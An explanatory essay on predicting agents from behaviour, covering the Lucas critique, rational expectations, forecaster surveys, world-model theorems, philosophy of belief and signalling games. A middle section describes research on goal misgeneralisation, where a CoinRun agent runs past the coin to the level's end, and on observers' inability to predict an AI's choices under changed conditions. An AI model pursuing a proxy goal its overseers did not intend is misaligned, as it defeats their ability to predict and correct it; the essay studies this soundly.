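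| What people do when inflation rises to 5% | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go on expecting 2% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Close half the gap each year | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Expect last year's inflation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hear the new policy announced and believe it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted line gives the right answer only for people who never notice that inflation has changed.

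Lucas derived a relation between inflation and output from the behaviour of sellers. A seller who sees the price of her own product rise can't tell whether her product has become more valuable or all prices are rising. She should produce more in the first case but not in the second, so she raises output by an amount that depends on how much each kind of price change usually varies. If the two have equal variance, she treats half of any unexpected price rise as a rise in the value of her product. If the variance of the general price level triples, she treats only a quarter of it that way, and her response halves. A government that makes inflation more erratic in order to exploit the relation therefore weakens it.

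The same thing can happen with a single consumer. Suppose a woman spends 90% of what she regards as her lasting income, and each year she moves her estimate of it 40% of the way towards what she actually earned. If her income rises by £1,000 for no known reason, she spends £360 more in the first year. An economist who watches her for long enough can work out this rule and predict her spending very well. Then the government promises her an extra £1,000 a year for life. The rule still predicts that she will spend £360 more, but she spends £900 more because she knows the money will keep coming.

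Lucas's general argument is that the equations in these models describe how people respond to their circumstances. The best response depends on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations used to evaluate it. The resulting errors can be large. In the 1960s the United States introduced a tax credit for firms that bought new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions works partly because firms expect it to end and hurry to use it. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the assumption of permanence implies, though he thought accounting more realistically for investment delays would reduce the figure.

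He did not deny that the forecasts were good, but he pointed out that forecasters hardly used data from before 1947 and often re-estimated their equations. If an equation had recently been predicting too high, they lowered its constant by the average error. With such corrections, a model can keep up with gradual changes in people's behaviour even if it omits their causes. Its forecasts succeed on new data from roughly the same conditions partly because the forecasters keep adjusting it.

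Under the critique, whether a new policy makes an equation useless depends on how much expectations matter and how much they change. Keynesian economists tried to test whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour in the 1970s, and they generally looked for other causes of that decade's high inflation and unemployment.

Lucas's remedy was to model the people whose behaviour the equations describe. If the economist knows what sellers want and expect, she can work out what they would do under a policy that nobody has tried. This is a strong argument for rational-agent models, because she can't work that out from a line fitted to inflation and output. But the approach works only if people adjust to new conditions. A firm that always adds 50% to its costs will keep doing so even when the best markup changes. The economist also needs some account of what people expect.

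### Rational expectations

Lucas took his account of expectations from the economist John Muth, who introduced the term "rational expectations" in 1961. On this account, people act on the true probabilities. If government policy produces average inflation of 5%, people expect 5%.

Economists who assume rational expectations treat people as if they knew the process that generates inflation, without specifying how people make their forecasts. Lucas denied that this assumption credits people with "unnatural powers" of seeing through a new policy at once. He thought economists could predict how people would respond to a policy only if economists and the public understood it in the same way, for example because the government had announced a rule and kept to it. When a government follows no settled pattern, economists have no good way to work out what people will expect.

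The word "rational" is misleading here because the assumption requires beliefs to be accurate rather than well founded. If Omar's horoscope happened to give the right probabilities of rain, his expectations about the weather would be rational in Muth's sense. A shopkeeper who has studied twenty years of prices, but has had no chance to hear about a new policy, might expect 2% inflation when the true average is now 5%. Her expectation is justified, but it is not rational in Muth's sense.

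Economists can test the assumption by checking whether anything people knew when they made a forecast helps predict its error. If people know the true process, nothing should, because they could have used that knowledge to make a better forecast.

### Forecasters who adjust too little

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that became a widely cited article in 2015, tested this on the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the United States. For each quarter they calculated how far the average inflation forecast had moved since the previous survey, and how far inflation later turned out to be above or below the new forecast. They then fitted the equation

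$\text{error} = c + \beta \times \text{revision}$

If the forecasters were fully informed and rational, β would be zero. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated it at 1.23 for 1969 to 2010, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by 1.23 points, so the forecasters had revised in the right direction but by too little.

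This can happen even if every forecaster is reasonable. Suppose they all expect 2% inflation, and news arrives that would lead a well-informed person to expect 4.2%. If only 45% of them take in the news, the average forecast rises to 3%. If inflation then averages 4.2%, a revision of 1 point is followed by an error of about 1.2 points. On this reading, the estimate implies that a typical forecaster updates her information every six to seven months. The estimate fits equally well if all forecasters update constantly but have noisy information, and so give new information less than half the weight in their forecasts.

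Coibion and Gorodnichenko concluded that the forecasters were rational but lacked full information. They also showed that the same equation would result if forecasters knew what to expect but revised their published forecasts slowly to give clients a consistent story. As evidence against this explanation, they found similar patterns in the expectations of consumers, who have no clients.

Later work on individual forecasts is less favourable to the forecasters. If people use limited information well, the *average* forecast can adjust too slowly, but an individual's errors should still be unpredictable from what she knew. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, found instead that individual forecasters stay too close to their own earlier forecasts, and he rejected limited information as the explanation. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic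 Fluctuations*, used machine learning to work out what people could have predicted from public data, and found that even professionals gave too much weight to their own judgement. A lack of information doesn't easily explain this, because the data were available to everyone. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018) also review differences between the traditional assumption and the evidence on how people form expectations.

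The pattern in the average forecasts may depend on conditions. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports work by Tabor and Roman Frydman that splits the data into periods. They estimated β at 1.117 for the 1970s, when inflation was high and erratic, but at 0.072 for 1980 to 2019, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An economist who had learned in the 1970s to correct the average forecast for slow adjustment would therefore have made it worse by making the same correction in the 1990s.

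Tabor and Frydman think the forecasters may have been rational throughout, because nobody could have foreseen how inflation would change. As Tabor explains, Ina Hajdini and André Kurmann have also shown that even fully informed people can make predictable errors if inflation sometimes switches from one pattern to another. If there is a 10% chance each year that inflation will jump from 2% to 12%, the correct expectation is 3%. In a decade without a jump, someone who expects 3% is one percentage point too high every year, and an observer who saw only that decade would probably call her biased.

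So the surveys are strong evidence against the claim that people always forecast as if they fully knew the true process, but a predictable error isn't enough to show that a forecaster reasoned badly. The Lucas critique doesn't require a claim this strong, because expectations that adjust slowly will still eventually undo the gain from higher inflation, as the second row of the table shows.

### An agent that ran past the coin

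Artificial agents can also behave unexpectedly when their surroundings change. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents that were rewarded only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. An observer could have predicted a trained agent's behaviour well in similar levels by assuming that it was seeking the coin. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent tended to miss it and run on to the end.

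Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps the skills it learned in training, such as avoiding enemies, but uses them to do something other than what its trainers rewarded. The reward was correctly specified, since it depended only on the coin, but in training an agent that ran to the wall would have earned the same reward as one that sought the coin.

Later experiments showed that more varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, although they had never seen one in the other four-fifths. Even this small variation meant that running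 to the wall no longer earned the full reward.

How often an agent collects a coin can be a poor guide to whether it is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected 59.13% of the coins when they could be elsewhere, but a baseline agent collected 55.50% because coins often lay on its path. The researchers thought the small difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it continue right past the coin. They also reported that an agent trained with a different method learned to pursue the coin itself. That agent kept learning in the new levels but received no information there about its reward.

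"It seeks the end of the level" predicts the original agent's behaviour better than "it seeks the coin", but it may also be wrong, because the agent might only have learned to keep moving right. Moving the coin can't distinguish these two explanations, since these levels all run from left to right, but a level that ran from right to left could.

### Two models of the same treatments

In CoinRun the observers were wrong about the agent's goal. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, the observer knows the AI system's goal and that it maximises expected utility. She still can't tell whether it will choose treatment A or B once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level, because two world models fit everything she has seen.

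We can see where the two models come from by imagining five equally common kinds of patient, whom nobody can tell apart in advance. Kinds 1 and 4 already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces.

| Kind of patient | Already at that blood pressure? | Works normally | Works with the second drug, on model 1 | Works with the second drug, on model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
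| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |

The models agree on how often each treatment normally works at each level of blood pressure, and they agree that the second drug makes no difference to kinds 1 and 4. But the data don't show what happens to the other three kinds when something changes their blood pressure. The models contain different assumptions about this, so a system with model 1 would choose B for patients on the second drug and a system with model 2 would choose A.

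In their first theorem, Bellot and colleagues state when an observer can rule out a decision. She can be sure that the system won't make it if, given everything she has seen, the worst possible result of some alternative is better than the best possible result of that decision. Otherwise, some world model that fits all the data would lead the system to make it.

In the example, she knows that among the two-fifths of patients who already have the right blood pressure, treatment B works for all and treatment A works for half. Among the other three-fifths, either treatment might work for anywhere from none to all of them. B's overall success rate could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1, and A's from 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so she can't rule out either treatment.

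She would do better if the change were smaller. Suppose nine-tenths of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Suppose also that the patients in this group for whom B worked made up 70% of all patients, and those for whom A worked made up 30%. B's overall success rate would then be at least 70%, and A's would be at most 40%, even if A worked for everyone in the remaining tenth. She could be sure that the system would not choose A.

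Data from several environments also help, because each can narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out nothing if the system's only information about a change in the patients is that one has occurred. The same is true if the system pursues a substitute for the patients' health, as the CoinRun agent pursued a substitute for the coin, and the observer knows nothing about how that substitute is related to health.

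Lucas criticised models that left out what people want and expect. Here the observer has a rational-agent model that is true of the system, and she knows the system's utilities, but she does not know what the system believes about situations that have not yet come up.

### Competence that requires a world model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has a world model. Three of them also helped prove that some agents must have one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. They show how to work out the environment's probabilities using only what the agent does when given each goal.

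The term "world model" has several uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call by that name. In the theorem it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
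- The probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, including goals that offer a choice, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer".
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance.

The last assumption concerns only how well the agent does. It need not satisfy Savage's axioms or have consistent preferences.

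The proof works by giving the agent choices, much as bets reveal a walker's probability of rain. Suppose a robot has a button that turns a light green with some unknown probability. We ask the robot to choose between getting more than k green lights in 100 presses and getting at most k, and to show its choice by going through the left or right door before it starts pressing. For low values of k, a capable robot will choose more than k. If it switches to at most k at about k = 30, the probability of a green light must be about 0.3. We can repeat this for other actions and states until we have the whole model.

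If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

$\sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

For P = 0.3, goals of 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is about 0.2, but it falls to 0.02 if the agent can do the same for goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have learned a lot about its environment. For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, five times the event's probability, so a capable agent might be badly wrong about the probability of an unlikely disaster.

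The number of steps matters because, as the researchers also prove, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to a fielder just because she can catch balls. Her rule of running so that the slope of her gaze rises steadily serves a single goal, and she couldn't use it to decide between two long sequences of tasks.

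Real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. The environment was tiny, so the experiment is only modest evidence about agents in the real world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see all of their surroundings and only need to be competent at a narrower range of goals.

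Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a theorem in 2024 about changes in the environment rather than the goal. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a *causal* world model, which captures what depends on what. They argue that this takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose two gauges in a factory always move together. A robot can learn what each of its actions does to both gauges, and plan well, without knowing which gauge drives the other, but it needs to know this if someone disconnects one.

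The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. An agent that is good at many goals in one environment must be right about the effects of its own actions there, which is roughly what Bellot and colleagues assume. Both models of the treatments meet that condition, but they lead to opposite decisions when a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. An agent that could cope with enough changes of this kind would have to know more. But an observer can't use the 2024 theorem to attribute that knowledge to an agent without evidence that it copes with the changes, and success under the old conditions doesn't provide that evidence.

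### A world model without reasoning

The theorems support a stronger conclusion than a representation theorem does. Savage's method can assign beliefs to any agent with suitable preferences, whether or not those beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their method recovers the environment's real probabilities, and the agent couldn't perform as well as it does unless its behaviour reflected them.

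A second version of the theorem covers agents whose beliefs may be false. It recovers what the agent believes about its environment, provided that the agent acts nearly as well as possible *by the standards of its own world model*. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it, so it can't be used to show that the agent does.

Even the first version leaves open how the agent chooses. A program could consist of an enormous table listing a good action for every goal in every situation. The method would extract an accurate world model from this program because the table's entries depend on the environment's probabilities. But the program only finds the right row and takes the action listed there, without predicting or comparing anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent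 uses one to plan.

Researchers have to examine an agent's internal workings to find out whether it uses a model of the world. In some experiments, they locate a part of a neural network that seems to represent the state of the world, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. They then alter that part and check whether the network acts as if the pieces had moved. If it does, the representation helps to produce the network's behaviour, which a table recording only that behaviour could not show.

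The theorems also don't depend on how the agent got its information. The program's table could come from millions of trials, from another agent's table, or from random entries that happened to be right. In all three cases, the program would behave the same way and the method would extract the same world model. Richens and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what the agent *knows*.

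## What the attributed beliefs and utilities are

What correct predictions can prove about an agent depends on what the attributed beliefs and utilities are. Behaviourists take them to be summaries of behaviour, so an economist who fits utilities to a shopper's purchases is summarising the purchases. Mentalists take them to be real mental states that help to cause behaviour, and fictionalists take them to be useful inventions. Interpretivists hold that an agent has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict it by treating it as rational.

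### Behaviourism

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay: only people's choices count as evidence for an economic theory, the theory's content is only what it implies about choices, and the theory should ideally represent people as maximising something. If the claim about content is right, two theories that imply the same choices in every situation are the same theory.

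Behaviourism is attractive because many combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices. If a woman always orders tea, a behaviourist doesn't have to decide whether she likes tea and maximises her utility or hates it and minimises her utility, because he treats these as two ways of describing the same pattern of orders. An economist who wants to know how a tax on tea would affect sales needs only that pattern. Brain scans can't refute the theory either, since it implies nothing about brains.

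Dietrich and List reply that a theory's evidence differs from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still conclude that people have preferences that cause their choices. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices forever, since other sciences have often found ways to observe what they once could not.

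The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple at dinner, she takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and small apples, she takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. She may be following a rule of politeness, seeking her host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about which apple to take in company. All three explanations fit her choices, but each involves different thoughts.

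A behaviourist could suggest leaving her alone with the bowl, which might separate some of the explanations and would require only another observed choice. But the economist also has to decide how to describe what she chose. She looks inconsistent if she took "the medium apple" the first time and rejected it the second, but not if she took "the largest apple I can politely take" both times. The right description depends on how she sees her options. In her 2021 defence of revealed preference theory, Johanna Thoma accepts that economists need this much psychology to describe the options, but maintains that they can still treat preferences among those options as patterns of choice. The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point about behaviour in general. The same movements might be throwing, or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause.

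### Mentalism

Dietrich and List argue for mentalism as follows:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories require are real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

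Physicists believe in electrons on this basis, although they see only the traces electrons leave. Dietrich and List add that playing the right role is at least a sign of a mental state. Beliefs represent the world to an agent, and preferences motivate her to act. A model can simplify these states, as a physical model simplifies a planet. Economists don't have to identify them with particular brain processes.

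The argument starts from our *best* theories, so a model doesn't qualify just by predicting choices. Dietrich and List cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who distinguishes models that only predict choices correctly from models that also match the process behind them. Dietrich and List want economists to look for the second kind, using evidence such as choices in new situations and what people say about their reasons. The model of Ruth's umbrella choices predicted them correctly, but the better theory is that she copies her neighbour.

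Moscati objects that decision theory has no single best theory. Expected utility theory, prospect theory and theories built on simple rules each attribute different mental processes to people, so a mentalist who accepted all of them would have contradictory accounts of the same mind. Dietrich and List could answer that nearly all economic theories include something that plays the role of a preference. That might justify believing that people have preferences, but not that a particular walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella.

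### Fictionalism

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that behavioural economics relies on as-if arguments just as traditional economics does, although behavioural economists often claim that their models are better because they describe how people really think. Someone who literally followed prospect theory would have to put a number on every gain and loss, distort the probabilities, multiply each number by its distorted probability, and add the results, which is even harder than calculating an expected utility. Gigerenzer prefers models in which people follow simple rules.

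Moscati thinks that those models are as-if models too. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed one called the priority heuristic. Suppose a woman can have £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £40. According to the heuristic, she first compares the worst outcomes, £30 and nothing. They differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize, so she takes the £30 without considering anything else. But the heuristic applies only if neither option is worth at least twice as much as the other on average. To check this, she would have to calculate that the gamble is worth £32 on average, and a simple rule should make that kind of calculation unnecessary.

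Moscati's *Psychological Narratives in Decision Theory* (2025) reviews the psychological stories that accompany nine models economists have developed since the late 1970s to replace expected utility theory. He argues that the stories come from everyday psychology and are best understood as "as-if" constructs. They make the models more persuasive and also explain people's choices despite being fictional, so he rejects the assumption that an explanation has to be true. For example, the story that people dread losses more than they value gains helps an economist think about what would happen if a shop called a price difference a discount instead of a surcharge, and a behaviourist who discarded the story would lose this help.

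A realist will ask why a false story should give the right answer about the shop. If the story keeps giving right answers in new conditions, one explanation is that people do dread losses, even if they never multiply anything. The difficulty of the arithmetic is also weak evidence about unconscious processes. Fielders can't describe the gaze heuristic accurately, but researchers found good evidence in how they run that they use it. Moscati regards theories of unconscious processes as further stories because their support is only indirect, but so is the support for electrons. The disagreement among decision theories is a better reason for his view, though he accepts that future research may resolve that disagreement.

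### Interpretivism and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people could have real beliefs without having anything like sentences stored in their brains. We take what he called the *intentional stance* when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If you throw a brick at someone, you can immediately predict from the intentional stance that she will duck. To predict this from physics, you would have to trace the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals through her nerves. On Dennett's view, having beliefs consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

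Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses data compression to argue that this view does not make beliefs depend on whoever is doing the predicting. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but sending a description of the bars takes far fewer.

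Now suppose the printer gets nine dots wrong. Ten bits are enough to specify the position of any dot, so listing the errors takes only 90 bits. Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can specify the errors in about 730 bits. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, knowing about the bars saves no bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Gładziejewski (2025) writes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that real patterns exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compressibility.

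Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones assumes that the bars will continue and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in the errors and is wrong only 5% of the time, but his method takes much more work. Both do better than chance, and Jones may get as rich as Brown by placing more bets. Dennett thinks scientists often make the same trade-off as Jones, such as when economists assume that people in markets are perfectly rational and perfectly informed.

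He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and every cell is visible. Mathematicians have proved that some huge arrangements of cells would work as a computer, and a computer can play chess. An observer who realised that trillions of cells were playing chess could predict a later arrangement by working out White's best move. Her prediction could be wrong if the program played badly or stray cells damaged the computer, but she would avoid having to apply the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps.

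Dennett contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can produce an orderly result without any of them containing a plan of it. For example, evolution has given birds wings that follow the principles of aerodynamics, but nothing in a bird has to represent those principles.

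Robert Nozick asked Dennett about an alien who could predict everything from physics alone and so never need the intentional stance. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered that anyone who did without it would miss something real. For example, the alien could calculate that a phone call, a text message and a wave from the kerb would each bring a taxi, without noticing that all three are ways of asking for one.

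In *Game Theory, Game Situations and Rational Expectations*, Hédoin (2016) applies Dennett's view to economics. He argues that economists can attribute rational expectations to the players of a game without crediting them with implausible mental abilities, because the expectations reflect real patterns in behaviour. But he finds that this doesn't justify the further assumption that all the players are rational, all know that they are, all know that they know it, and so on.

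### A machine that looks up its replies

If Dennett is right, enough predictive success of the right kind is sufficient for having beliefs. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that casts doubt on this. His own target is the behaviourist idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The machine works like this:

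1. There is a limit to what people can type in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A user types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence.
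4. The user types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on.

For an hour, the machine replies as sensibly as Aunt Bertha would to anything the user types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. His objection applies only to systems that produce their replies in the way this machine does. He would count a machine with its own ability to learn and solve problems as intelligent, even though people had built it, and he would say the same of Martians who behaved as we do but whose minds worked very differently.

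Block also describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Someone who took him for a brilliant player would predict his moves well, but if one grandmaster went home, he would have nobody to copy. The lookup machine is a harder case because changing the conversation doesn't expose it. The user can change the subject, announce surprising news or set a trap, and the programmers have already stored a sensible reply. So within the hour, a model that treats the machine as Aunt Bertha succeeds on past data, on new data and after conditions change.

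By Dennett's test, the pattern in the machine's replies also seems real, because "It answers as Aunt Bertha would" is much shorter than a list of all the conversations. An interpretivist might accept that the machine has beliefs. If the user says the kettle is on fire, the machine moves to a different place in its list, and this affects what it prints later, much as a memory would. But the reply is appropriate only because a programmer imagined someone mentioning a burning kettle and wrote down what to say.

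A defender of behaviourism might instead deny that the behaviour of Block's machine is good enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. This reply must identify a flaw in the behaviour, even though Block stipulates that every answer is sensible.

Another response is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose users could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, and an hour allowed 50 turns. The programmers would need to store replies for $1000^{50} = 10^{150}$ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real machine that replied well for an hour would have to generate its replies from far less stored material, using regularities in what a sensible person would say.

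A machine that can't be built can still be a counterexample to a definition, so the fact that this one can't be built doesn't save the claim that having beliefs consists in being predictable. But that fact matters a great deal when we use behavior as evidence. If a real system gives sensible answers to a vast range of questions that nobody prepared for, it almost certainly isn't looking up complete conversations, though it might still work by something well short of reasoning.

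The short description of Aunt Bertha compresses the machine's behaviour, but the machine doesn't use that description to produce its replies. An interpretivist could avoid Block's counterexample by requiring that a believer generate its behaviour from something much more compact than a list of answers. But we could only check this by knowing how large the system is or how it works, so predictable behaviour would no longer be enough to show that it has beliefs.

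### Counting the interpretations

Even without Block's machine, an interpretivist has to say *which* beliefs a predictable system has. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study this question in a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett. They assume the observer knows how likely the system is to take each action after any sequence of inputs and earlier actions, so she knows everything about its behaviour, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

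An interpretation in this framework is an imaginary environment with a goal built into it. The environment responds to the system's actions with new inputs, and at each step it registers success or failure, which the system can't see. The interpretation fits if no other behaviour would have a higher chance than the system's of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment stands for what the system believes about its surroundings, which may be completely false, and success stands for what it wants.

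A thermostat switches the heating on below 18 degrees and off above. This behaviour is optimal if the thermostat believes that an inspector will call once, at an unknown time, and wants the room to be comfortable then. It is also optimal if the thermostat wants to win and believes that it is in a quiz where "on" is the right answer to low numbers, "off" is the right answer to high ones, and a single mistake rules out winning.

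McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation under which its behaviour is optimal. Even a machine that chooses its actions by tossing a coin behaves optimally if we interpret it as believing that it will succeed whatever it does. They also prove that if a system never acts at random, some interpretation makes its behaviour the only optimal one. Under that interpretation, the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. An observer therefore can't show that something is an agent just by finding a goal for which its behaviour is optimal.

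Two interpretations of the same behaviour can even attribute very different degrees of belief. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step and landing in situation X. Otherwise it fails and lands in situation Y. It can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring another success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. Since the system needs only one success, it should choose B. An observer can explain this choice equally well by saying that the system is now certain it is in Y, or that it is 90% confident it is in X but knows it has nothing left to gain there. The system's evidence supports the second interpretation.

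The framework doesn't rank the interpretations that fit, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this omits Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. Compression can help here. For a chess computer, the quiz interpretation would have to list the right answer for every position, whereas "it wants checkmate" covers them all. For a thermostat, "on below 18 degrees" is already so short that attributing beliefs doesn't shorten the description. But compression can't decide between interpretations of about the same length, such as the two accounts of the woman who orders tea.

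The framework also ignores how an agent represents what it believes. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues treat these as the same belief because both describe the same state of the jar. But the difference might affect how long the person takes to answer a question or what mistakes she makes.

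### What accurate predictions would prove on each view

Suppose Ruth had kept taking her umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above 50%, even after her neighbour moved away and no matter what else anyone changed. If behaviourism is true, this would prove that she has the utilities and probabilities in the model, or others that imply the same choices, because having them is just choosing this way. But it would show only that her choices are consistent.

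On the mentalist view, her choices would be evidence, but not proof, that she has real preferences and beliefs about the weather. An economist would also have to compare the model with other explanations of her behaviour, using evidence about how she makes up her mind. If fictionalism is true, successful predictions would show that the model is useful, and perhaps that it explains her choices, but would leave open whether anything in her mind corresponds to its utilities and probabilities.

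Predictive success would prove most if interpretivism is true. It would then establish that Ruth has beliefs and desires, though not which ones if several interpretations work equally well. It would not establish that she reasons from them. Block's machine only looks up its replies, so an interpretivist who accepts that it has beliefs must accept that a system can have beliefs without reasoning from them. Predictive success also would not show that Ruth's belief about the rain is justified, since she might have got it from a horoscope.

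## How a signal can be reliable without anyone believing anything

Block's lookup machine gives sensible replies because its programmers thought of them in advance. In simpler kinds of communication, signals can become accurate even though nobody has ever thought about what they mean. Philosophers use a game that David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969) to study how this happens.

### Lewis's signalling game

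A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it. One of Lewis's examples is the arrangement between Paul Revere and the sexton of a Boston church in 1775. The sexton would hang one lantern in the tower if the British were coming by land and two if by sea, and Revere would spread the right warning.

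The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals (A and B) and two acts. The sender has four possible rules, since she can send either signal in each state, and the receiver also has four. Of the sixteen pairs of rules, two always win. Lewis called these *signalling systems*. In one, A goes with state 1 and B with state 2, and in the other the signals are swapped. Two more pairs always lose, and the remaining twelve win half the time because at least one player does the same thing whatever happens.

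Neither signalling system is better than the other, so the players need a way to settle on one, and they can't discuss it if they don't yet have a language. In Lewis's account, the players are rational, and each follows a system because she expects the other to follow it. A precedent may be enough to create that expectation. Lewis also required *common knowledge* of the arrangement, which roughly means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

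The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether signalling could start among agents that have no expectations about one another. Bacteria, for example, exchange chemical signals without such expectations. In some of Skyrms's models, rules for signalling spread through a population because the individuals that follow them do well. In others, single players repeat whatever has worked before.

### Learning to signal with urns

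Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, studied players who only repeat what has worked. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. A round goes like this:

1. A fair coin picks the state.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal on it.
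3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on it.
4. Both players put their balls back. If the act matched the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn she drew from. Otherwise nothing changes.

The probability of a choice is therefore proportional to the number of balls for that choice. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) identifies this rule as the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law.

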